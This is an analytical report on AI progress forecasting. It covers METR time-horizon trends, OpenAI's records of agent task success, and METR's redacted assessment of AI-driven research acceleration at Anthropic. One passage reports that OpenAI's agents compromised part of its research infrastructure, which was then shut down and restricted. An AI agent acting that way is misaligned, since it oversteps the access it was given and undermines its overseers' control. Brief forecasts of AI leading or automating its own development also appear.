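### Grading the scenario against events

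The authors have also compared the *AI 2027* scenario with later events. They judged that events in 2025 moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in the later 2026 update they put the figure at 70% to 90%. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At a steady 65% of that pace, it would arrive in March 2028, and at 90%, in May 2027.

The authors gave these grades to their own work. They chose which predictions to count, how to measure progress on each and how to combine the results. Small choices like these can change the grade a lot, as a footnote in Lifland and Kokotajlo's response shows. GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. Measuring from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release in February gives a doubling time of about seven months, which matches the slow long-run trend. Measuring from 1 April, the date they give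 for the forecast's publication, Lifland and Kokotajlo get about four months, which matches the fast trend. But they count 3.2 months from April to August, and the interval is 4.2 months. The correct interval gives a doubling time of 5.3 months, about midway between the two trends.

An independent grader could avoid such problems by fixing the list of predictions in advance, but even a perfect grade on dates would be weak evidence that the simulation was sound. The original version gave a superhuman coder about a 55% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and the corrected version gives about 30%. If the coder arrives in time, a reader who started out thinking either version equally likely to be the better forecast should raise the probability for the original to 65%, so a hit would favour the version with the known bug. If the coder doesn't arrive, that probability falls only to 39%. A single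 event provides little evidence for choosing between two such wide forecasts, and a predicted date can be right because errors in opposite directions cancelled.

Intermediate measurements give more chances to find a fault in the forecast, but early ones provide little evidence about the superexponential curve. If the horizon starts at 15 minutes in April 2025 and first doubles in 4.5 months, forecasts with constant and shrinking doubling times both give 29 minutes on GPT-5's release date. The two forecasts don't differ by a factor of two until November 2026, about 19 months after the start. Even that difference may be hard to detect with a single measurement, since METR's interval for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 spans a factor of more than four.

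## Comparing the trend with measurements of real work

Even a careful refit of METR's data describes only performance on METR's tasks. Checking whether a horizon of several hours means that an AI model can do several hours of someone's job requires a second source of data. Since September 2026, OpenAI has published records of how often its coding agents complete the work that its own researchers give them. The writer Ramez Naam compared the trend with these records and a similar chart from Google, and concluded that the trend overstates what AI can do in real research by a factor of more than 30.

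### The companies' data

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers January to July. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. It sorted the tasks by the estimated time a human would have needed. Success generally rose at several task lengths, but people still steered the agents a lot. Over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a human four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

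The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, reports how often agents finished tasks on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor a training run, but on 35% of requests to launch one and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that serve AI models to users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the update, also reports success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments to train and test AI models.

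According to Naam, Google DeepMind released a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model, but it covers only one period and so can't show a trend.

### Naam's two analyses

In September, Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Part of his case was that real AI research is harder than the benchmarks and forecasts imply. He said he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and called for better data.

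After OpenAI's update, Naam returned to the comparison in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. He used the companies' success rates to find the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, and got about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward from the raw data to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools.

He then used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to estimate 80% horizons on METR's scale for AI models of the same generation. He relied on a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The estimates were roughly nine hours, which is 33 times OpenAI's figure, and roughly six hours, which is 41 times Google's.

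Naam puts the gap between 16 minutes and the original *AI 2027* scenario at more than a hundredfold. That multiple depends heavily on which point of the scenario's curve is used. A hundred times 16 minutes is about 27 hours, but he also says the curve reaches tasks of several months by now, and one 167-hour month is about 630 times 16 minutes.

Naam also finds that the gap is widening. From June to October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than the scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts. He accepts that the charts may be accurate for the benchmark and credits both METR and the *AI 2027* team with expecting some gap. Hanania uses Naam's result more bluntly in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, citing his chart against a critic who had argued from METR's data and other benchmarks that very advanced AI is close.

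### Whether the comparison is fair

A gap between two horizons is informative only if both use the same success rate, similar tasks, the same definition of human time, the same AI models and the same amount of human help. METR's suite and OpenAI's records differ on most of these:

| | METR's task suite | OpenAI's records |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Self-contained and fully specified | Whatever staff hand over |
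| Human time | Measured on hired professionals, or estimated by experts | Estimated, for an unspecified human |
| AI models | One named model at a time | Whichever agents staff were using |
| Human help | None during a run | None in the November figures; allowed in September's |
| Judge of success | A program | An AI classifier, with unclear outcomes left out in September's figures |

Naam compares horizons at the same success rate, which many comparisons fail to do. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) notes that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Comparing a 50% horizon from METR with an 80% horizon from a company would therefore create a 5.5-fold gap from the mismatch in success rates alone.

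The AI models are less closely matched, because Naam compares OpenAI's records with an extrapolation from ECI scores. This matters little, since the extrapolation adds only about a factor of two to the gap. Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, had an 80% horizon of about four hours on METR's chart. That is already 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, and the agents in OpenAI's October data were mostly newer.

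Differences in whose time is measured could explain much more of the gap. METR times skilled outsiders, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers did on fixes to METR's own code. OpenAI does not specify in its post whose time its estimates represent. If they represent the time of a researcher who knows the codebase, the 16-minute horizon corresponds to between 80 minutes and 4.8 hours of an outsider's time, and the 33-fold gap shrinks to between 1.8 and 6.6. No correction is needed if the estimates already represent an outsider's time. OpenAI could check by timing its own staff and hired programmers on a sample of the same tasks. Even if this difference explained the whole gap, Naam's warning would still be useful to anyone who reads METR's hours as hours of an OpenAI researcher's work.

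Whether tasks finished with human help count as successes matters about as much. Suppose agents finish 35% of tasks of a given length alone and another 35% after a person steps in. The success rate is 35% if helped tasks count as failures and 70% if they count as successes, a difference of 1.47 in log-odds. With a typical slope of b = 0.6, that is 2.4 doublings, so counting helped tasks as successes makes the horizon 5.4 times as long.

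METR's agents get no help, so a session in which a researcher rescues an agent that has gone wrong is a failure on METR's terms. But METR's instructions are also complete from the start, while a researcher who expects to steer the agent may begin with a vague request and fill in details later. Supplying those details is part of setting the task, so counting only unaided successes could leave out some sessions that should count. A fair count would separate clarifications from rescues, which means having people read a sample of the sessions.

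Bad requests distort an 80% horizon more than a 50% horizon. If 10% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With b = 0.6, this shortens the measured 80% horizon by a factor of 2.2, but the 50% horizon by only 1.3. If 20% of requests are impossible, even a perfect agent only just reaches 80%. Naam was right to adjust for this, but the size of the adjustment is a judgement, and his headline comparison uses the 80% horizon, which is more sensitive to it. He reports that other reasonable adjustments leave his overall conclusions much the same.

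The kinds of task differ too. Lee points out that real tasks are often tied to other tasks and other people, that their goals change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Newsroom America reported that in METR's November evaluations, AI models were weaker on work that needs judgement. A 30- or 40-fold gap between kinds of work is not unusual even within METR's own research. In its January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, METR reports that horizons in mathematics are close to those in software, while horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. It puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

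The note, by one of the original paper's main authors, also explains why a benchmark tends to overstate what AI models can do. METR mostly writes tasks that AI models cannot do yet but might manage within a year or two, which may select for the kinds of work where progress is fastest. Companies also train models on machine-scored tasks, which adds to the effect. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting artificial general intelligence. It finds that the best attempts to measure this gap so far are odd experiments such as simulated vending machines and a real café with an AI manager.

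### Which tasks staff hand over

METR gives every AI model the same tasks, but OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to delegate. OpenAI warned that changes in those choices may explain part of the improvement since March, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

A change in the mix of tasks could look like a large gain in capability. Suppose half the tasks of a certain length are monitoring training runs, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and half are writing serving code, where they succeed 25% of the time. The overall success rate is 52%. If staff shift to 70% monitoring and 30% code, the rate rises to 63% even though the agents are no better. With b = 0.6, that rise looks like three-quarters of a doubling in time horizon, or 97 days of progress at METR's rate of 131 days per doubling.

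OpenAI's September data suggest that the mix of tasks its staff gave to agents changed. Between January and August, staff greatly increased their use of agents for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two kinds of work with the highest reported success rates. That would make progress look faster than it was. But staff also began to delegate higher-level work, which would make progress look slower. OpenAI could remove most of this uncertainty by reweighting each month's tasks to a fixed mix, or by running old and new agents on the same stored sample of requests.

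### Level shift or slope change

If real work lags the benchmark by a constant factor of 33, the gap is five doublings. At 131 days per doubling, agents would reach any given horizon in OpenAI's research about 22 months after reaching it on METR's suite. Forecasts for 2027 would then move to 2029, but the growth rate would stay the same. Naam's claim that the gap is growing is stronger, because it implies that the horizon grows more slowly on real work than on the benchmark.

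OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of METR's trend. Mid-March to mid-October is 214 days, or 1.63 doublings at METR's rate. With b = 0.6, the log-odds of success at any fixed task length should rise by 0.98. Applied to March's figures, this rise gives predicted October success rates of 44% on 2–4 hour tasks and 28% on 4–8 hour tasks. The actual rates were 46% and 35%. On long tasks, agents at OpenAI improved at least as fast as METR's trend implies.

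This seems to contradict Naam, but he measured growth at 80% success, which the agents reach only on much shorter tasks. A logistic curve through the two published bands, placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, shows how both results could be true. The calculation below first uses a separate slope for each month, as METR does for each AI model, and then fits one slope to both months.

| Curve | 50% horizon, March to October | Doubling time | 80% horizon, March to October | Doubling time |
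|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate slopes | 51 to 133 minutes | 153 days | 13 to 16 minutes | 572 days |
| Shared slope | 37 to 150 minutes | 106 days | 7 to 28 minutes | 106 days |

With separate slopes, the curve becomes flatter between March and October, so the 80% horizon hardly moves while the 50% horizon more than doubles. With a shared slope, both horizons double faster than METR's. Two bands of task length are too few to show which assumption is right, and the 80% horizons lie far outside them. The October value of 16 minutes matches Naam's figure partly by luck, since his includes an upward adjustment. Success rates for shorter tasks, which OpenAI also tracks, would show which assumption is right.

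If the curve did flatten, agents got much better at hard tasks without becoming much more dependable on easy ones. That could reflect a real limit on reliability, or a steady share of bad requests that caps success on short tasks however good the agents are.

Security measures at OpenAI may have made agents' work harder during the period Naam chose, June to October, without any change in their ability. On 20 July the company shut down part of its research infrastructure after its agents had compromised it, then restored it with significant new restrictions. In August it confined its Astra model to more secure environments. Four months is also a short period for a comparison, since METR's trend predicts less than one doubling in that time.

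General measures of capability show no slowdown over the same period. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's best AI models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of the ECI, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 in Epoch AI's own estimate. By Naam's rule of five points per doubling, these rates correspond to doubling times of 111 and 130 days. The evidence for a level shift is therefore fairly good, but the evidence for a slope change is limited to one success rate at one company over a few months.

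### Marcus on reliability and scope

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI progress, objected to METR's chart on similar grounds before the company data existed. In May 2026, METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview alarmed people on social media. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the estimate was for 50% success, which he considers a low bar because he sees unreliability as the main weakness of such systems.

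Marcus is right that an AI model with a 16-hour horizon cannot be trusted with 16-hour tasks. But the choice of success rate may matter less for a forecast than it seems. If 80% horizons stay four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a forecaster who requires 80% success has to wait nine to eleven months longer for the same horizon. The delay grows only if the curves relating success to task length are becoming flatter, which is why the OpenAI data on short tasks matter. Marcus notes that nobody knows whether the trend holds at 95% or 99% success.

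Marcus also rejected the idea that Mythos Preview had "broken" the chart by solving nearly all of METR's tasks, arguing that plenty of room remains at 80% or 95% success. This argument is weaker than he suggests, because the shortage of hard tasks makes those horizons uncertain too. METR derives its horizons at different success rates from the same fitted curve.

Marcus's other main objection is that the chart covers only software. He expected Mythos Preview to complete under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, of the jobs in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of paid online work. He also suspects that much of the recent progress came from giving AI models tools such as code interpreters and automatic checkers, which suit coding and mathematics better than other work. If so, the trend could slow once developers have got what they can from those tools, and it would be a poor guide to jobs where answers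 can't be checked automatically. METR's own figures for computer use and coffee support his point about scope, but they give only the level of the horizon in those fields and don't measure how fast it is rising.

### From a longer horizon to automated work

Even a horizon measured on real work would not show how much of that work AI can take over. METR warns that a 50% horizon does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks. Some tasks are worth automating only at 98% success or more, because mistakes are serious or hard to spot. On a logistic curve with b = 0.6, an AI model with a 12-hour 50% horizon reaches 98% success only on tasks of about eight minutes. Horizons at such high success rates depend heavily on the choice of curve.

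Doubling the time horizon does not double the share of work automated. METR explains that a better AI agent needs help less often but gets stuck in more complicated ways. Suppose an agent needs eight interventions of 15 minutes each on a project, or 120 minutes in total. Its successor needs only four, but each takes 25 minutes because the person has to untangle more work, for a total of 100 minutes. Human effort falls by only 17%, even though the number of interventions halves.

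The time people spend instructing and checking agents limits the gain further. Suppose a task takes a person four hours by hand, while instructing an agent and checking its work takes 40 minutes. If the agent succeeds half the time and the person does the task by hand when it fails, the person spends an average of 160 minutes per task, so work goes 1.5 times as fast. Doubling the agent's horizon raises its chance of success to 65% (again with b = 0.6), which cuts the average to 125 minutes and raises the speed-up to 1.9. However long the horizon becomes, the speed-up cannot exceed six unless instructing and checking take less than 40 minutes.

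By the same arithmetic, agents with a short 80% horizon can still be valuable. OpenAI asked researchers, in two separate questions, how much of their team's computing power and how much of its staff they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of the computing power and 40% of the staff. These answers are hypothetical and come from people who build the product, but they are consistent with work in which a failed attempt takes a few minutes to check and a success saves hours.

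METR is also cautious about horizons of months or years. All the tasks in its suite are self-contained, while most human projects of that length involve working with others. An AI model with a three-year horizon might be able to replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or it might need no manager at all. METR's suite has no tasks with repeated human interaction, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

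To convert a horizon into a research speed-up, METR would want to know, for tasks of different lengths, how long people spend prompting an agent, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves. It suggests getting this from coding-tool logs or screen recordings. AI companies hold those records for the research that matters most to these forecasts.

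## Reanalysing data that a company keeps confidential

On 5 November 2026 METR published an analysis of confidential records from one of these companies, Anthropic. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its AI models about twice as fast as before. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis, but they can judge the terms on which METR worked and how much of the conclusion the published figures support.

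### The terms of access

METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026). They interviewed key staff about 15 times on a wide range of subjects, which were fixed in advance and excluded the most sensitive ones. METR's summary of the data it saw, quoted by thezvi, includes benchmark scores for unreleased AI models, past gains in training efficiency, training compute, headcount, staff surveys, code output and spending on AI agents. Anthropic redacted the detailed version of that list and in a few cases refused to share information it considered too sensitive.

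METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its AI models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. METR's closer tie was to two Anthropic researchers, who collected data, ran analyses and commented on its work throughout. METR believes they know as much as anyone at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration. Their help probably prevented many misreadings, but METR also relied partly on Anthropic to learn which data existed and how to interpret them.

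METR then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but removed most of the best evidence for them. METR concedes that the result lacks "evidence transparency" and that the public has to trust METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report's opening pages, includes this admission.

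### The estimate

The main public evidence is a trend in the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's AI models rose before and after October 2025. The published figures describe several different things:

| Growth compared with the earlier rate | What the figure covers |
|---|---|
| 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) | AECI scores of Anthropic's AI models since October 2025 |
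| 1.1 to 2.9 times | The same comparison under other analysis choices |
| 1.4 times | The comparison with all developers' AI models included |
| About 2 times (1.3 to 3 would not surprise METR) | METR's overall judgement of Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks |

At 1.9 times the old rate, one year brings as much progress as 23 months did before, which is why METR describes the past year as worth roughly two.

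The 95% interval excludes a constant rate of growth, but the range across analysis choices almost reaches it. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. The weight that estimate deserves depends on how defensible the choices behind it are, and a reader should look for those choices before relying on the interval. METR reached its overall judgement by weighing all the evidence, including the confidential part, and did not state a probability for the range of 1.3 to 3.

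METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 probably exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its AI models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make its own series more trustworthy. Outsiders could test the second explanation by scoring several companies' older AI models on new benchmarks that no company could have trained for.

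### What unreleased AI models add

Shortly before METR's report, Anthropic gave a figure of 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5, the technical document it published with the model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October, respectively.

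If the unreleased AI models are left out, a sceptic could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised this possibility at the time. It estimated that Anthropic had made about half a year's normal progress in two months and asked whether the boost was temporary. thezvi thinks the unreleased models rule out a single jump.

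The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 supports that view. Suppose scores grew at the old rate all year, except for a jump in the sixth month worth four extra months of progress. A line fitted to evenly spaced AI models from that year would show growth of about 1.6 times the old rate after nine months and 1.5 times after twelve, because each later model reduces the jump's effect on the slope. With a single jump, adding recent AI models should therefore have lowered the estimate, but it rose. Three AI models are too few to rule out a second jump, though.

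Inconsistent dating can also make recent progress look faster than it was. Suppose a company normally releases an AI model two months after it finishes training. If an analyst dates released models by release and unreleased ones by the end of training, the newest points lie two months too early. Twelve months of progress then appear to have taken ten, and a true ratio of 1.6 looks like 1.9. The analyst can avoid this by dating every model by the end of training.

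### The earlier period and the dividing date

METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio of the later growth rate to the earlier one. If a normal rate would have been 20% faster than the one METR used, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.6. The normal rate would have to be 90% faster for the acceleration to disappear.

Epoch AI's data on public AI models make some catching up plausible. The best score on its index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, with no sign of a further speed-up in late 2025. A company that went from 7.5 to 14 points a year would show almost exactly METR's ratio while only reaching the pace of the leading AI models. But Epoch AI's index differs from Anthropic's. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's contains more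 coding and agent tasks, while high scores on Epoch AI's depend more on mathematics. Epoch AI's data also leave out unreleased AI models, which are the ones that raised METR's estimate.

If an analyst picks October 2025 as the dividing date because the data seem to bend there, the interval is too narrow, as with any break chosen from the data. METR could show how much the choice matters by repeating the estimate with each month from mid-2025 to early 2026 as the dividing date.

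A single dividing date also implies a sudden change, but the change may have been gradual. If the growth rate rose steadily from March 2024 to October 2026, a ratio of 1.9 between the two periods would mean that scores were growing at about 2.25 times the earlier average by the end. METR's figure would then understate the acceleration as of October 2026. METR lists recent increases in some growth rates among the reasons it may have underestimated the acceleration.

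These findings all concern tasks with answers that are easy to check. METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks" and is less certain about broader work. Epoch AI gave the same warning about the speed-up it found in public data. The bias may run in both directions, since METR also saw evidence that AECI scores have sometimes grown more slowly than the real-world effects of AI.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

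METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute may still have contributed to progress, but it grew no faster than before, so something else has to explain the whole increase. If compute and better methods had each supplied half of the earlier progress, as the *AI 2027* simulation assumes, the contribution from methods would have to rise 2.8-fold, from 0.5 to 1.4, to bring the total from 1 to 1.9. METR writes that it would have found a marked acceleration surprising for this reason, since research normally brings diminishing returns. According to thezvi, METR's team did not expect one, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

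METR guesses that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this substantially uncertain. The trend line is not enough to calculate AI's share, because it only compares two periods, and any other change at Anthropic after October 2025 would also affect the result. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, so the 80% figure holds only if AI's contribution grew during 2026 while the other causes faded or stayed small.

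If the guess holds for the 1.9 figure, Anthropic would now be progressing at 1.18 times the old rate without the additional help from AI (1 + 0.2 × 0.9). That help would then make progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be (1.9/1.18). Progress can therefore be twice as fast as a year ago but less than twice as fast as it would be without AI, so readers of Anthropic's statements need to check which comparison the company is making.

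The staff's own estimates are much higher. In informal Slack polls, employees with access to the most capable internal AI model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. If AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times as fast but the other half, such as waiting for experiments, takes as long as before, the work as a whole is only about 1.8 times as fast.

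In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had shown that people calibrate such answers badly. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposed a stricter meaning for these multiples. Under this definition, a fourfold gain means that Anthropic's AI is as valuable to the company as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour without it. The post describes a gain of that size as very unlikely.

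### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic has published several measures of how much AI speeds up its work, and they are not interchangeable. In June 2026, *When AI builds itself* reported that Anthropic's engineers were each producing eight times as many lines of code a day, but added that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In its August risk report, the company wrote that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident in that assessment because its most concrete tests were saturating. By September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and the Haiku 5.5 card later gave 1.7.

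METR also read the private version of the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that the report's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

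METR is right about that, because with this much uncertainty nobody could tell 1.97 from 2.1. The public wording made a borderline estimate look reassuring. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded in a second report that Anthropic's public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Being able to compare the public and private reports is probably the clearest benefit of inviting METR in, since an outsider with only the public report could not have known that the private one was worded less confidently.

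### The dispute over the redactions

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions on the day the report came out. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He accepts that Anthropic "redacted a lot" and that this makes METR's work harder to check. But he argues that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He thinks Anthropic made the right decision but says it is still weighing the drawbacks. He also writes that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that METR had complete independence in forming them.

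The roadmap argument is a good reason to hide methods but a weaker reason to hide the size of the effect. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Some of those estimates might have revealed methods, for instance by showing which stage of training had improved most, but a single number for the whole company would not.

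Brinsa complains that the public got the verdict without the evidence. Anthropic chose what to redact, and it has a large stake in how people read the rest. When the report appeared, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, in what could be the largest such offering ever. Investors may like evidence of fast progress, and regulators may not, so it is hard to say which way this interest would bias the redactions. That uncertainty is a drawback of letting the company decide. thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them in exchange for the investigation, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

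The redacted evidence persuaded most of METR's team, but it is not proof. thezvi takes METR to be implying that it makes a stronger case than the public evidence. But METR also writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them.

McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to model capabilities. That analysis would be most useful if it included the AECI score and training date of every model in the series, because outsiders could then refit the trend themselves.

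### How forecasters reacted

Cotra, who works at METR but did not write the report, concluded from it that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy. The forecaster Peter Wildeford concluded more generally that anyone who looks only at public AI models will miss the acceleration. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on automation and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

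thezvi, who collected these reactions, changed his own forecast only slightly because he had already expected something similar. He was more surprised that others were surprised. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's range just reaches the top of that forecast, so the report counts against it without quite refuting it.

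How much the report should shorten a forecast depends heavily on which speed-up in METR's range is correct. At the 2023 trend's 131 days per doubling, the line from Claude Opus 4.5 reaches 167 hours in September 2027. If time horizons speed up by the same factor as AECI scores, it reaches 167 hours in April 2027 with a speed-up of 1.3, November 2026 with 1.9, and June 2026 with 3. Time horizons may not speed up by the same factor, because the two measures use different tasks.

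Forecasts of runaway progress also assume that the acceleration will continue to grow. thezvi writes that, by naive extrapolation, AI systems that can improve themselves without people are less than a year away. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it has little confidence in its current view. Anthropic also redacted the analysis, so readers have the least evidence about the assumption that matters most to the longer forecasts.

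### What a redacted report can still disclose

An analyst who cannot publish the evidence can still publish a good deal about it. METR's report shows most of what is possible:

| Disclosure | In METR's report |
|---|---|
| What the analysts saw and what the company refused | A summary list of data, and a statement that Anthropic withheld a few items |
| Which evidence they could not discuss | A table of the important evidence, open and redacted |
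| The company's reason | To remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers" |
| Sensitivity to analysis choices | A range of 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Disagreement among the analysts | Most of the team accept a factor of about two, but disagreements remain |
| Payment and help | No payment, free tokens, and close work with two Anthropic researchers |

Reviewers can describe confidential material more exactly when there is less of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which also concerns the February risk report, names each nonpublic document it relied on, such as an internal review and the list of survey questions. It also states that METR had read five passages missing from the public version. Readers therefore know roughly how much is hidden and where.

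Anthropic accepted narrower redactions in a separate scheme that it announced on 15 October, three weeks before METR's report came out. The scheme gives six METR employees access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the upper two can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require narrowly defined redactions from them, but they can dispute these in public without revealing the content. Even METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the AI models. Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, which experts consider a threat to their independence.

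Two further steps would place little burden on a company. METR could publish a cryptographic hash of the full report, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, so that a court or a later reviewer could confirm that they had the original. It could also publish dated predictions of how unreleased AI models will score on public benchmarks. Once Anthropic releases Models 2, 3 and 4, Epoch AI could score them on its own index, and outsiders could test METR's trend without Anthropic's permission.

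## Reporting a reanalysis and replying to one

METR had to leave most of its best evidence out of its report on Anthropic, but an analyst who works from METR's public files can publish everything needed to repeat the work. Some reanalyses of those files still omit what a forecaster needs most. Barry's March note for METR, for example, gives new horizons under eleven other curves but no new doubling time.

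### What to include

A complete report of a reanalysis contains the following:

- The claim under test, stated as an exact quantity, such as the doubling time of the 50% horizon for AI models released since 2023. Ambiguous words need a definition too. Nguyen and Fithian use "model" only for statistical models and call language models "AIs".
- The published figure and the analyst's own reproduction of it, both unrounded.
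- The version of the data and of METR's code, and a public copy of the analyst's own code.
- Every specification the analyst ran, including those that changed little. Barry mentions that dropping the weights on task families, or dropping the short software actions, changed horizons by less than 10%.
- The effects on the level, the slope and the forecast date, each given separately.
- What the analyst could not test, and which data would make the test possible.
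- The part AI played at each stage. Besides the code, ErnestScribbler's disclosure covers the repository's documentation (drafted by AI), the ideas (joint) and the post itself (written by a person).
- Contact with the original authors, what changed as a result, and any ties to them. Such ties are common in a small field. Nikola Jurkovic, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* timelines forecast, is also among the contributors to METR's November update by Kinniment and colleagues.

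If the analyst deposited a plan beforehand, the report should list every departure from it. According to *About the Journal*, a replication journal hosted by the University of Münster has its reviewers compare the plan with the final report, and a "reproducibility manager" confirms that the shared data and code reproduce the reported results. Someone who publishes on a forum has no such staff but can ask another analyst to download the files and run everything once before publication.

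### A sample results table

The table below summarises three reanalyses in this form. It converts each level shift into a delay at METR's 131 days per doubling.

| Reanalysis | Quantity | Change in level | Delay caused by the level | Doubling time | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ErnestScribbler, counting failed human attempts | 50% horizons | 28–47% longer | −1.5 to −2.4 months (earlier) | Changes by less than 10% | Whether stronger baseliners took harder tasks |
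| Barry, using other success curves | 50% horizons of recent AI models | Up to 35% shorter | Up to 2.7 months | Not reported | Effect of failed human attempts |
| Moss, averaging over tasks of the same length | 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 minutes, against METR's 42 | 13 months | 4.3 months, same as METR's | Errors in the human times |

Even a 10% change in the doubling time moves the 167-hour date by only about two months, so the first two rows would make little difference to most plans. The third row would matter to someone planning around 2027, but METR's staff dispute it, and a note under the table should say so.

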